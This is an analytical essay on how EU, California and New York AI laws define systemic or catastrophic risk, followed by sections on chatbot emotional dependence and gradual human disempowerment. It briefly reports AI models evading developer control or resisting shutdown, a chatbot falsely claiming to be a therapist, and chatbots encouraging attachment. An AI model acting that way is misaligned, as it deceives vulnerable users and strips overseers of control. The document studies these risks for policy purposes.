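The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, pose a systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must meet three conditions:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
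- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them.

The phrase "society as a whole" is broad enough to cover almost any large indirect effect. The word "foreseeable" seems to exclude unknown unknowns, but actual effects also count, so an unforeseen harm can become a systemic risk once it has begun.

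The condition about high-impact capabilities is more restrictive, partly because the most advanced models keep changing. A dangerous capability that only the newest models have this year might be available in ordinary models two years later. More people could then use it to cause harm, but the risk might no longer be specific to high-impact capabilities.

According to Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law, systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and events that start a chain reaction affecting a whole city, community or field of activity. The last example describes how a harm spreads but not what causes it, so it could cover some unforeseen harms.

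The academic literature contains many more candidates. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) identifies 13 categories of systemic risk from a review of 86 documents. One of these, "irreversible change", covers lasting damage to social structures, cultural norms and human relationships, and is close to Amodei's fifth category. The paper also concludes that systemic risks tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source.

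### A fixed list and a duty to look further

The Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't give them a procedure for identifying those risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides one in its Safety and Security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote for the European Commission. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act.

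Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes attacks or accidents easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

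It must also search for other systemic risks, in three steps:

1. The company lists risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to consider what it knows about similar models, serious incidents and near misses, as well as relevant information from the EU's AI Office.
2. It analyses the nature and possible sources of each risk.
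3. It decides which of the risks are systemic and stem from its model.

For the first step, Samwald and colleagues give examples that companies must draw on, including risks from concentration of power and risks to public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and non-human welfare. A company following the Code therefore has to consider more than weapons and cyberattacks. It also has to take account of where AI research and adoption seem to be heading, even when the data don't allow a complete assessment.

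In the second step, a risk has to meet conditions taken from the Act's definition. Six other characteristics also count towards treating it as systemic. It may:

- grow with a model's capabilities
- grow with a model's reach
- arrive faster than people can respond
- set off other risks
- be hard to reverse
- need only a few people or events to start it

Speed is thus a reason to take a risk more seriously, although a slow harm can still qualify.

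Once a company identifies a systemic risk, it treats that risk much like the specified ones. It writes scenarios, gathers evidence, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses it again. The company must complete the full process before putting a model on the EU market.

This procedure is more definite than OpenAI's 2023 promise to look for unknown unknowns, because it specifies what information a company has to consider and when. But the company still decides which risks pass the third step, and each one that passes creates more work for it. It can't drop any of the four specified risks.

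The need for scenarios may also favour familiar dangers over indirect ones. A company could struggle to write a scenario for "risks to society as a whole" and conclude that it had found no risk definite enough to assess.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make it riskier to ignore the Act, but they don't specify how thoroughly a company must search for risks beyond the four the Act names. The Commission would have to show that a company's search was inadequate, which is harder than showing that it skipped a required test.

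### How the fixed list shrank

The Code went through three drafts, and the fixed list became shorter each time until the final version:

| Version | Listed risks | Treatment of other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | There might be others, such as risks to public health |
| Second draft | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of human oversight, manipulation, discrimination | Companies had to consider further risks, including "any other risks" with large-scale negative effects |
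| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | A separate list was mostly optional |
| Final version, July 2025 | The same four | Companies have to search across five broad types |

Automated AI research was the entry closest to the dangers of rapid progress. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explained that it was on the first list because it could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable results. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved it under loss of human oversight. The final version includes the ability to automate AI research, along with abilities such as long-term planning, as a possible source of systemic risk. A company has to consider this ability when analysing other risks but doesn't have to assess faster AI development as a risk in itself.

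The second draft also gave the considerations behind its list, including whether major international frameworks already recognised the risk, whether a developer could assess it meaningfully, and whether existing work had shown how to assess parts of it. These are sensible ways to choose risks for a compulsory test, but they make it almost impossible for a newly discovered danger to get on the list. The draft made up for this with its open-ended clause and a statement in the preamble that missing commitments did not excuse companies from dealing with systemic risks as they emerged.

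The third draft's list of optional risks caused the biggest dispute. The drafters moved discrimination to this list, which also included privacy, arguing that other laws or other parts of the AI Act could deal with these risks better. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe objected in Euronews (2025) that companies could now choose whether to consider some of the most serious risks to fundamental rights. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter to the Commission, made a similar complaint about fundamental rights and child sexual abuse material.

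The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) found gaps in the other laws. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires broad risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a model developer might not run one. The organisation also pointed out that outside assessors would look only at the risks a company had already selected. The draft did not require them to look for risks the company had left out, which is what an independent check on an open-ended search most needs to do.

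The underlying disagreement was about what "specific to high-impact capabilities" means. The third draft excluded risks that didn't arise from the distinguishing features of the most advanced models. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that companies should also consider how widely people use these models, since a familiar harm can become much larger when thousands of products depend on one model. It added that some familiar harms get worse as models become more capable, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against it.

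Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the first draft, warned that the draft's risk categories could divert resources from risks better supported by recent evidence. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticized the second draft for leaving companies too much room to judge whether a risk such as election manipulation was serious enough. A longer list of named risks might address this second criticism, but a broader catch-all would give companies even more discretion.

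The final version was a compromise. Companies must now search for risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination and privacy, but a risk still has to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, told the IAPP (*European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*) that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that model developers had won important concessions.

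The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs preferred a narrow scope. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and they expected hundreds of models to pass that threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to make clear that the duties covered only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. This would spare smaller developers from investigating every possible social harm, but would also exclude harms that come mainly from wide use.

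### "Other grave harms" in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gave four kinds:

- **(A)** Mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **(B)** Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for.
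- **(C)** The same level of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.
- **(D)** Other "grave harms to public safety and security" that are about as severe as the first three.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an earlier version of the bill, which referred to "other comparably severe threats". Lawmakers therefore kept an open-ended clause through several months of amendments, even as they weakened other parts of the bill.

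Commenters on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* disagreed about how broadly courts might interpret clause (D). One feared that judges would read it in whatever way was politically convenient. Another was confident that judges would follow the text and offered to bet on it. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms but remained wary of overly broad enforcement.

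American courts often limit open-ended clauses through a rule called *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". When general words follow a list of specific things, judges presume that the general words cover only similar things. California's Civil Code has a related maxim that particular expressions qualify general ones.

A well-known example is *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). Congress had made it a crime to take a stolen vehicle across state lines, and defined vehicles as cars, trucks, motorcycles and any other self-propelled vehicle that didn't run on rails. William McBoyle was convicted over a stolen aeroplane, which fit the wording of the definition. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the listed vehicles all travelled on land and people were entitled to fair warning of what the law prohibited.

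The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Fischer v. United States*, two months before California's legislature passed SB 1047. The law at issue punished people for destroying or tampering with documents, or for "otherwise" obstructing an official proceeding. The court held that the preceding words limited "otherwise", so prosecutors had to show that a defendant had interfered with records, objects or other things used in the proceeding, or had tried to.

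Clause (D) would probably have received a similar reading. The other three clauses involve weapons, attacks or conduct that would be criminal, so a court could have confined (D) to violent or malicious acts. It would then have covered the developer of a model that helped terrorists poison a city's water in some new way, but not the developer of one that contributed to a general loss of purpose.

Clause (D) can reasonably be read more broadly. Unlike the vehicle law, it specifies how the other harms must resemble the listed ones, namely in severity. Lawmakers could also have required similar causes, but they did not. Even on this reading, the harm must be to "public safety and security", which fits deaths and riots much better than unhappiness or dependence.

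Other parts of the bill also limited the clause. A model had to cause or materially enable the harm, and harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count. Developers had to take reasonable care, so they wouldn't automatically be liable for a disaster that nobody could have expected. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, amendments prevented the attorney general from suing until a critical harm was imminent or had already happened.

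Together, these limits mean that clause (D) would have done little about unknown unknowns. It would mainly have helped with dangers that a developer knew about but the legislature hadn't listed. That is still useful, because a company may learn about a new danger from its own tests years before lawmakers do.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but he objected mainly to which models it covered, not which harms. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether people were using a model in a risky setting. The veto is therefore poor evidence that an open-ended category of harm was politically impossible.

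### Closed lists in California and New York

In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that mainly requires developers to publish their safety policies, follow them and report serious incidents. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

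- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

There is no fourth item for other harms. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same thresholds.

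The closed list leaves out some familiar dangers as well as unfamiliar ones. If criminals direct a model at every stage of a cyberattack, the model is acting with meaningful human oversight, so the attack doesn't fit the second item. SB 1047 would have covered it if the model gave precise instructions and the attack did enough damage to critical infrastructure. The EU's Code also covers models that help people carry out cyberattacks.

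New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a different closed list. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act, including its definition of catastrophic risk, much closer to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 and, largely, the amended RAISE Act |
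|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or injuries | "Mass casualties" | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Damage | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Causes | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous crimes | Weapons, autonomous crimes | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or certain crimes, evading control |
| Other causes | Yes, if comparably severe | No | No |
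| Must be a single incident | No | No | Yes |

Uuk and colleagues found that the systemic risks they studied tend to accumulate, so the single-incident rule in California's definition excludes the form these risks usually take.

### Testing the definitions on a new drug

Amodei's biological example shows how the definitions differ. Suppose a frontier model designs a drug that makes people much more intelligent. Regulators approve it, and wealthy people buy it first. Within five years its users hold most of the best jobs and many political offices, and some have also become more unstable. Protests over access to the drug turn into riots in 200 towns, and the riots kill 3,000 people in a year. Nobody has misused the model, and it has done what its developer intended.

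| Definition | Does the harm count? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(65) | Possibly | It affects society as a whole, but spreads through a drug rather than through AI products |
| The Code's specified risks | No | None of the four fits |
| The Code's search for other risks | Perhaps | The company should consider social effects but may decide they don't qualify |
| SB 1047, clause (D) | Probably not | Comparable in severity, but unlike the listed harms |
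| SB 53 | No | The model does none of the listed things |
| RAISE Act as first passed | No | There is no weapon or autonomous crime |
| Amended RAISE Act | No | The same reason as under SB 53 |

The answer is least certain under the AI Act. If only the most advanced models could have designed the drug, the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The riots are an actual negative effect on public security. But the condition that the risk can spread across the value chain fits a flaw passed from a model into thousands of products better than it fits a drug that one company invented and sold. A court could decide that the drug company and its customers are part of the chain because they used the model's output, or that the chain ends with the AI product.

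SB 53 excludes indirect effects through its list of causes, so changing its thresholds would not bring them in. A riot that killed 60 people in one night would still not count, because the model would have done none of the three things the law lists. Removing the single-incident rule and counting all 3,000 deaths would not change that.

It is less clear that a broader definition would have prevented the riots. A developer could make its model refuse to work on drugs that raise intelligence, but the same research might lead to a treatment for dementia. The developer also can't decide who will be able to afford the drug or how quickly regulators approve it. The broader definition might be most useful for giving early warning. A developer following the EU's Code has to report its risk assessment to the AI Office, which could then alert health regulators while the drug is still in trials. SB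 53 gives a developer no reason to look for such a risk.

### Fair notice

The main legal argument for a closed list is that people should be able to find out what the law requires before the state punishes them. A developer may learn what "other grave harms" means only when a court rules on a disaster. By then, the harm can look more predictable than it was. An ambitious prosecutor could also use an open clause against an unpopular company.

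American courts apply this principle most strictly to criminal law. They generally tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation with civil penalties, partly because companies can take legal advice and ask regulators what a rule means. SB 1047 relied on civil actions by the attorney general. Developers would also have owed only reasonable care, a standard courts already apply to new products without requiring a list of every possible injury.

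An open clause can give fair notice, as American workplace safety law shows. Besides following thousands of specific rules, employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. After a killer whale killed a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida in 2010, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration relied on this duty because no specific rule covered close contact with killer whales. SeaWorld argued that it hadn't had fair notice of what precautions the law required. An appeals court rejected this argument in 2014 because whales had injured trainers before and the company had already used similar precautions.

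A similar rule for AI could cover grave dangers that a developer, or the industry in general, already recognises. Like clause (D), it wouldn't cover dangers that nobody has recognised yet. But it would stop a company from ignoring a danger in its own test results just because the legislature hadn't thought of it. However, it might discourage companies from investigating, because finding a danger would create a duty to deal with it. The EU's Code reduces this problem by also requiring companies to look for dangers.

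### How the laws can change

A closed list goes out of date. After *McBoyle*, Congress took fourteen years, until 1945, to add aircraft to the law on stolen vehicles. That delay was tolerable for stolen aeroplanes, but a similar one could be far too long if AI produced a century of progress in a decade.

California can act faster than that, but an ordinary state law still takes effect only on 1 January of the year after it passes. If a new danger appears in October, after the year's legislative work has finished, an ordinary amendment would take effect about fifteen months later. At ten times the normal pace, those fifteen months would bring more than twelve years' worth of change. Lawmakers can make an urgent law effective immediately, but this requires a two-thirds majority in both houses.

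The people who wrote these laws expected some parts to age. They mostly provided for updates to the definitions of which models and companies the laws cover, and much less for updates to the harms:

| Law | What officials can revise or review | What happens to the definition of harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The Commission can change the computing threshold, and the AI Office can help update the Code | Article 3(65) needs new legislation, but the Code's search can cover new risks without it |
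| SB 1047, vetoed | A state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year | Only the dollar amounts would have changed, with inflation |
| SB 53 | From 2027, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year to the definitions of frontier models and developers | It needs new legislation, and the yearly review doesn't have to consider it |
| Amended RAISE Act | A new state office reports on developers every year | It needs new legislation |

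Computing thresholds need regular updates. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for adjusting them as better algorithms and hardware let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. But the same progress can also produce new kinds of harm. A review limited to the models could keep SB 53 aimed at the right companies but leave its list of dangers out of date.

The EU's Code is easier to revise than the Act, but someone still has to notice when it needs revising. The chairs suggested regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. According to the Future of Life Institute page, they also warned that at the AI Office it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier" and consider what it meant for the office's work. They proposed a foresight unit to do this. Even a law with an open-ended search for risks can therefore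 have the same weakness as OpenAI's policy if no one at the regulator is responsible for spotting what the companies miss.

Fair notice matters most when a law carries heavy duties and penalties, yet California's SB 1047, which imposed a duty to prevent harm, had an open category, while SB 53, which mainly requires transparency, has a closed one. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) says late amendments to SB 53 also cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm.

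A company needs much less warning to report a disaster than to prevent one, because it can report the disaster afterwards. The AI Act comes closer to this approach in its definition of a serious incident, which covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to outcomes such as death or serious damage to health. The definition doesn't require a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from human control. It might still exclude the riots over the drug, since the model didn't malfunction and there may be no particular AI incident to report. But it could cover a chatbot that unexpectedly contributed to a user's death, even if nobody had listed that danger.

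## Chatbot dependence and gradual disempowerment, two indirect effects that were later named

Researchers had listed unhealthy dependence on chatbots as a risk years before California regulated it, partly in response to a teenager's death. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over work that institutions now need people to do. A theoretical paper named it before anyone could identify clear victims. An early list of AI risks might have left both of these indirect effects in its catch-all category.

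### Early warnings about dependence

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) has a section on people treating chatbots as human. In its example, an anxious user asks a chatbot for therapy or a friend, and the chatbot claims to be a qualified therapist. The main worry is misplaced trust rather than attachment. The paper classifies this as an "anticipated risk" whose likelihood needs more analysis.

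By 2024, the warnings also covered emotional attachment. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, names 12 risks of generative AI, including "Human-AI Configuration", which covers over-reliance and "emotional entanglement". NIST left out speculative risks, so it must have thought there was some evidence for this one. Researchers had begun to collect such evidence. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Laestadius and colleagues found patterns of emotional dependence in 582 posts about mental health by users of the companion chatbot Replika.

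NIST's suggested grouping of its 12 risks put Human-AI Configuration under misuse. This was an awkward fit, because a lonely person who grows attached to a chatbot isn't misusing it.

OpenAI also raised the problem of emotional reliance early, in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's tests and risks. During early testing, some people spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked benign but promised to study the subject further. It also recognised that a chatbot that remembers its users offers "both a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence". But this discussion came under "Societal Impacts", and the Preparedness Framework's tests, which could hold back a release, didn't cover emotional reliance.

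Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues (2024), in *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF*, described human-like behaviour in AI systems as "prevalent yet understudied". A few months later, *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often it occurred in GPT-4o and three other models. Relationship-building was the most frequent kind, and every model validated the user in more than half of its messages.

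### A trial with 981 people

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). They defined emotional dependence as feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being separated from it, and problematic use as compulsive use with harmful consequences.

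| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time with the chatbot each day | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Either voice, compared with text | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Personal topics, compared with a free choice | Higher | Lower | Lower |

People who spent more time with the chatbot socialised less with other people. This is the trial's most worrying result, but participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a length of time. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more.

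Even the comparison between voice and text doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the format, because Fang and colleagues compared people who spent equal time with the chatbot, and the format itself affected that time. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice 6.16. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore matches unusually keen text users with typical users of the engaging voice.

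Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. Every participant used a chatbot, so there was no group without one for comparison, and holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The average participant spent 5.32 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user spent less than half an hour, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

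The results were still useful because some contradicted expectations. OpenAI had suggested in 2024 that voice might make attachment more likely, but at typical levels of use, text users were more dependent than voice users. They revealed more about themselves, and the text chatbot expressed empathy in 47% of its messages, compared with 29% for the neutral voice. Heavy users who discussed non-personal topics were also more dependent than those who chose their topics freely. Fang and colleagues suggest that some of them may have come to rely on ChatGPT for decisions rather than comfort.

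### Counting the people affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of trouble in a given week:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 |
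| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row. Because the product has hundreds of millions of users, even these small percentages amount to large numbers of people.

The figures are also rough. OpenAI compares the task to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 1,500 of a million users are unhealthily attached, a detector that catches 90% of them finds 1,350. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it adds about 1,000 mistakes, making the estimate more than 50% too high. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people have crises without it too.

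*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) gives a better idea of what attachment is like by examining the backlash when OpenAI moved users off GPT-4o. One user felt that their companion, Rui, could not exist on any other model. The study shows that replacing a model, even with a safer one, can hurt the people who depend on it most. It can't show how common such feelings are, because people who protest in public are unlikely to be typical users.

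### Testing replies rather than users

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on the new test and the October version scored 0.976. OpenAI had earlier praised GPT-5 for "avoiding unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" better than GPT-4o. That may have been true, but the low August score shows that GPT-5 still had much room for improvement, which readers could not have learned from such a general claim. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, so neither score represents ordinary use.

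The test grades what the model writes, not what happens to the user. A user could keep coming back every night even if the chatbot recommended human company each time. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) makes a similar point about conversations in which each reply was appropriate but the pattern caused harm. OpenAI has worked on recognising risks that only become clear over time, but has limited that work to self-harm and harm to others. To find out whether its changes reduce dependence, it would also have to follow users for months and ask about their lives outside ChatGPT.

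### Rules in California and China

Governor Newsom signed SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, in October 2025. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) quotes the bill's author on a Florida teenager who killed himself after forming an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. China published its rules on human-like AI services in April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and they took effect on 15 July.

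| | California | China |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging dependence | No ban | Banned |
| Break reminders | At least every three hours, for users known to be minors | After two hours of continuous use, for everyone |
| Minors | Measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Suicide and crises | A published protocol, with referrals to crisis services | A duty to intervene |

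California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) mostly addresses the worst outcomes of dependence. From July 2027, it requires companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Someone who gives up all their friends for a chatbot but never mentions suicide won't appear in that count. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but making a chatbot hard to leave isn't a violation.

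An earlier version of the bill would have banned unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use a chatbot more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the ban would restrict speech and that addiction to chatbots might not be serious enough to justify it. The final law has no such ban. The legislature also dropped independent audits, and the bill lost some supporters as a result. The law therefore does little about the business incentives that Amodei blames for unhealthy dependence.

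China's rules directly target those incentives. Just Security reports that they forbid companies from "excessively catering to users" in ways that induce dependence or damage real relationships. Companies may find it hard to tell kindness from excessive catering. They must also detect emotional distress, which means monitoring users' feelings in very private conversations.

Xinhua (2026) says the rules cover "sustained emotional interaction" but exclude task-oriented services such as work assistance and education. That could leave out people who depend on an assistant for every practical decision, as Fang and colleagues suspected some heavy users do. California's law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it probably covers a general assistant like ChatGPT.

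Both sets of rules also require companies to tell people when they are talking to AI, although California requires this for adults only if a reasonable person would be misled. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) treats disclosure as one of the things that can make human-like design acceptable. But the 2021 taxonomy cites evidence that people respond socially to human-like chatbots even when they know they are talking to a machine, so disclosure may do little to prevent attachment.

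### Foreseen, with low priority

Dependence on chatbots was a known risk. A 2021 taxonomy included a version of it, and a government agency and OpenAI, the largest chatbot company, both described it in 2024. OpenAI took at least a year after publishing its system card to make emotional reliance a standard safety test, and by its own account it was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025.

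Developers face hundreds of listed risks, most of which have not killed anyone, and the 2021 taxonomy was right to call for evidence before treating chatbot dependence as a major concern. OpenAI kept its promise to study the subject by helping to run the trial that Fang and colleagues published in March 2025. But it could have used its own records to estimate much earlier how many users were attached to its chatbot, and a rough estimate would have cost little compared with training a model.

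Delusions were more plausibly a surprise, since neither NIST's definition of emotional entanglement nor the discussion of emotional reliance in OpenAI's system card mentions them. A team looking for unhealthy attachment might still have found them, because it would have been reading the kind of conversation in which they appear.

### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. People influence institutions explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need human work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence matters more than it seems, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

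Suppose a government spends $1 billion on schools and better-educated workers later pay an extra $1.5 billion in tax. Even a selfish government has a reason to fund the schools. If AI does most of the work and the extra tax falls to $200 million, the schools survive only if voters or officials want them for other reasons. (The figures are invented.) Kulveit and colleagues see similar changes in three systems:

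| System | Why it needs people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending is about 70% | People earn less, so businesses have less reason to make what they want |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so those that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI systems can create and spread ideas without people |
| State | It needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders | It can tax AI profits and automate its police, army and offices |

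Competition drives gradual disempowerment, as in Critch and Russell's story about automated companies, and it pressures countries as well as firms. Chatbot companions are part of the cultural change because they offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from one another.

The effects can also reinforce one another. Suppose a government responds to mass unemployment by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People can then afford food and housing, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments often have less need to listen to their citizens. AI companies can also spend their growing profits lobbying against any policy that would slow them down.

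In the milder outcome, people live well but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford basic necessities, which could eventually lead to extinction.

### Objections to the argument

New technology has usually made people richer, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different because earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to do others, whereas AI might do almost all mental work better than people. Their argument holds only if AI becomes that general and customers don't keep paying extra for human teachers, nurses and performers.

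A stronger objection is that people can keep political power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. These examples show that explicit influence can be powerful. But neither shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army.

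People might also notice what was happening and stop it, perhaps with advice from AI systems that served their interests. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because each step would offer immediate benefits and the institutions that might organise resistance would be under the same pressures. Their argument seems too pessimistic about rules that bind all competitors at once. A law against child labour, for example, doesn't put the companies that obey it at a disadvantage to domestic competitors. The argument is more convincing for competition between countries, which have no common government to impose such a rule.

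*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because millions of people who had lost their jobs might elect a government that restricted AI, or a collapse in consumer spending might bankrupt the companies paying for AI. But the interruption would have to last, since a recession that delayed AI by three years wouldn't permanently restore anyone's bargaining power.

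The argument gives good reason to think that one source of human influence would weaken if AI replaced most labour. It doesn't show that voting and law would fail to make up for the loss, so it is weak evidence for any particular probability of catastrophe.

### Measuring lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring gradual disempowerment as it happens, using indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and how much popular culture people still create. They also suggest tracking how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are. OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment could be a first data point.

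These are proposals rather than results, and some would be easy to misread. AI could produce half of GDP while people kept the final say over all of it, or produce a tenth while making most of the important decisions. The fraction of decisions made by AI is closer to the concern, but measuring it would require a rule for when an executive who always accepts an AI system's recommendation counts as having made the decision.

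Wages could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on work by Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before AI can do every task. A government watching only wages would be reassured for most of the period when it could still act easily.

### How each risk left the catch-all

Chin gave gradual loss of control its own category in August 2025, seven months after Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. In Chin's pathway, AI displaces human labour until people can't afford basic needs. The pathway leaves out the milder outcome, in which everyone is comfortable but has little influence.

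| | Chatbot dependence | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Why it got attention | Deaths and other reported injuries | A theoretical argument |
| Measurement | A large trial, OpenAI's estimates and tests of replies | Proposed indicators |
| Who is responsible | Chatbot companies, under rules in California and China | No particular company or agency |
| What is still missing | Long studies that include people who don't use chatbots, and limits on profitable but harmful design in California | An agreed measure and a credible plan |

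A catch-all category doesn't seem to have helped with either risk. Dependence already had a name when OpenAI promised to study it, but no one had to test for it before a release. Amodei still put it in his catch-all in January 2026, three months after California had passed a law about it, so a risk can have its own rules and still be classified as a leftover.

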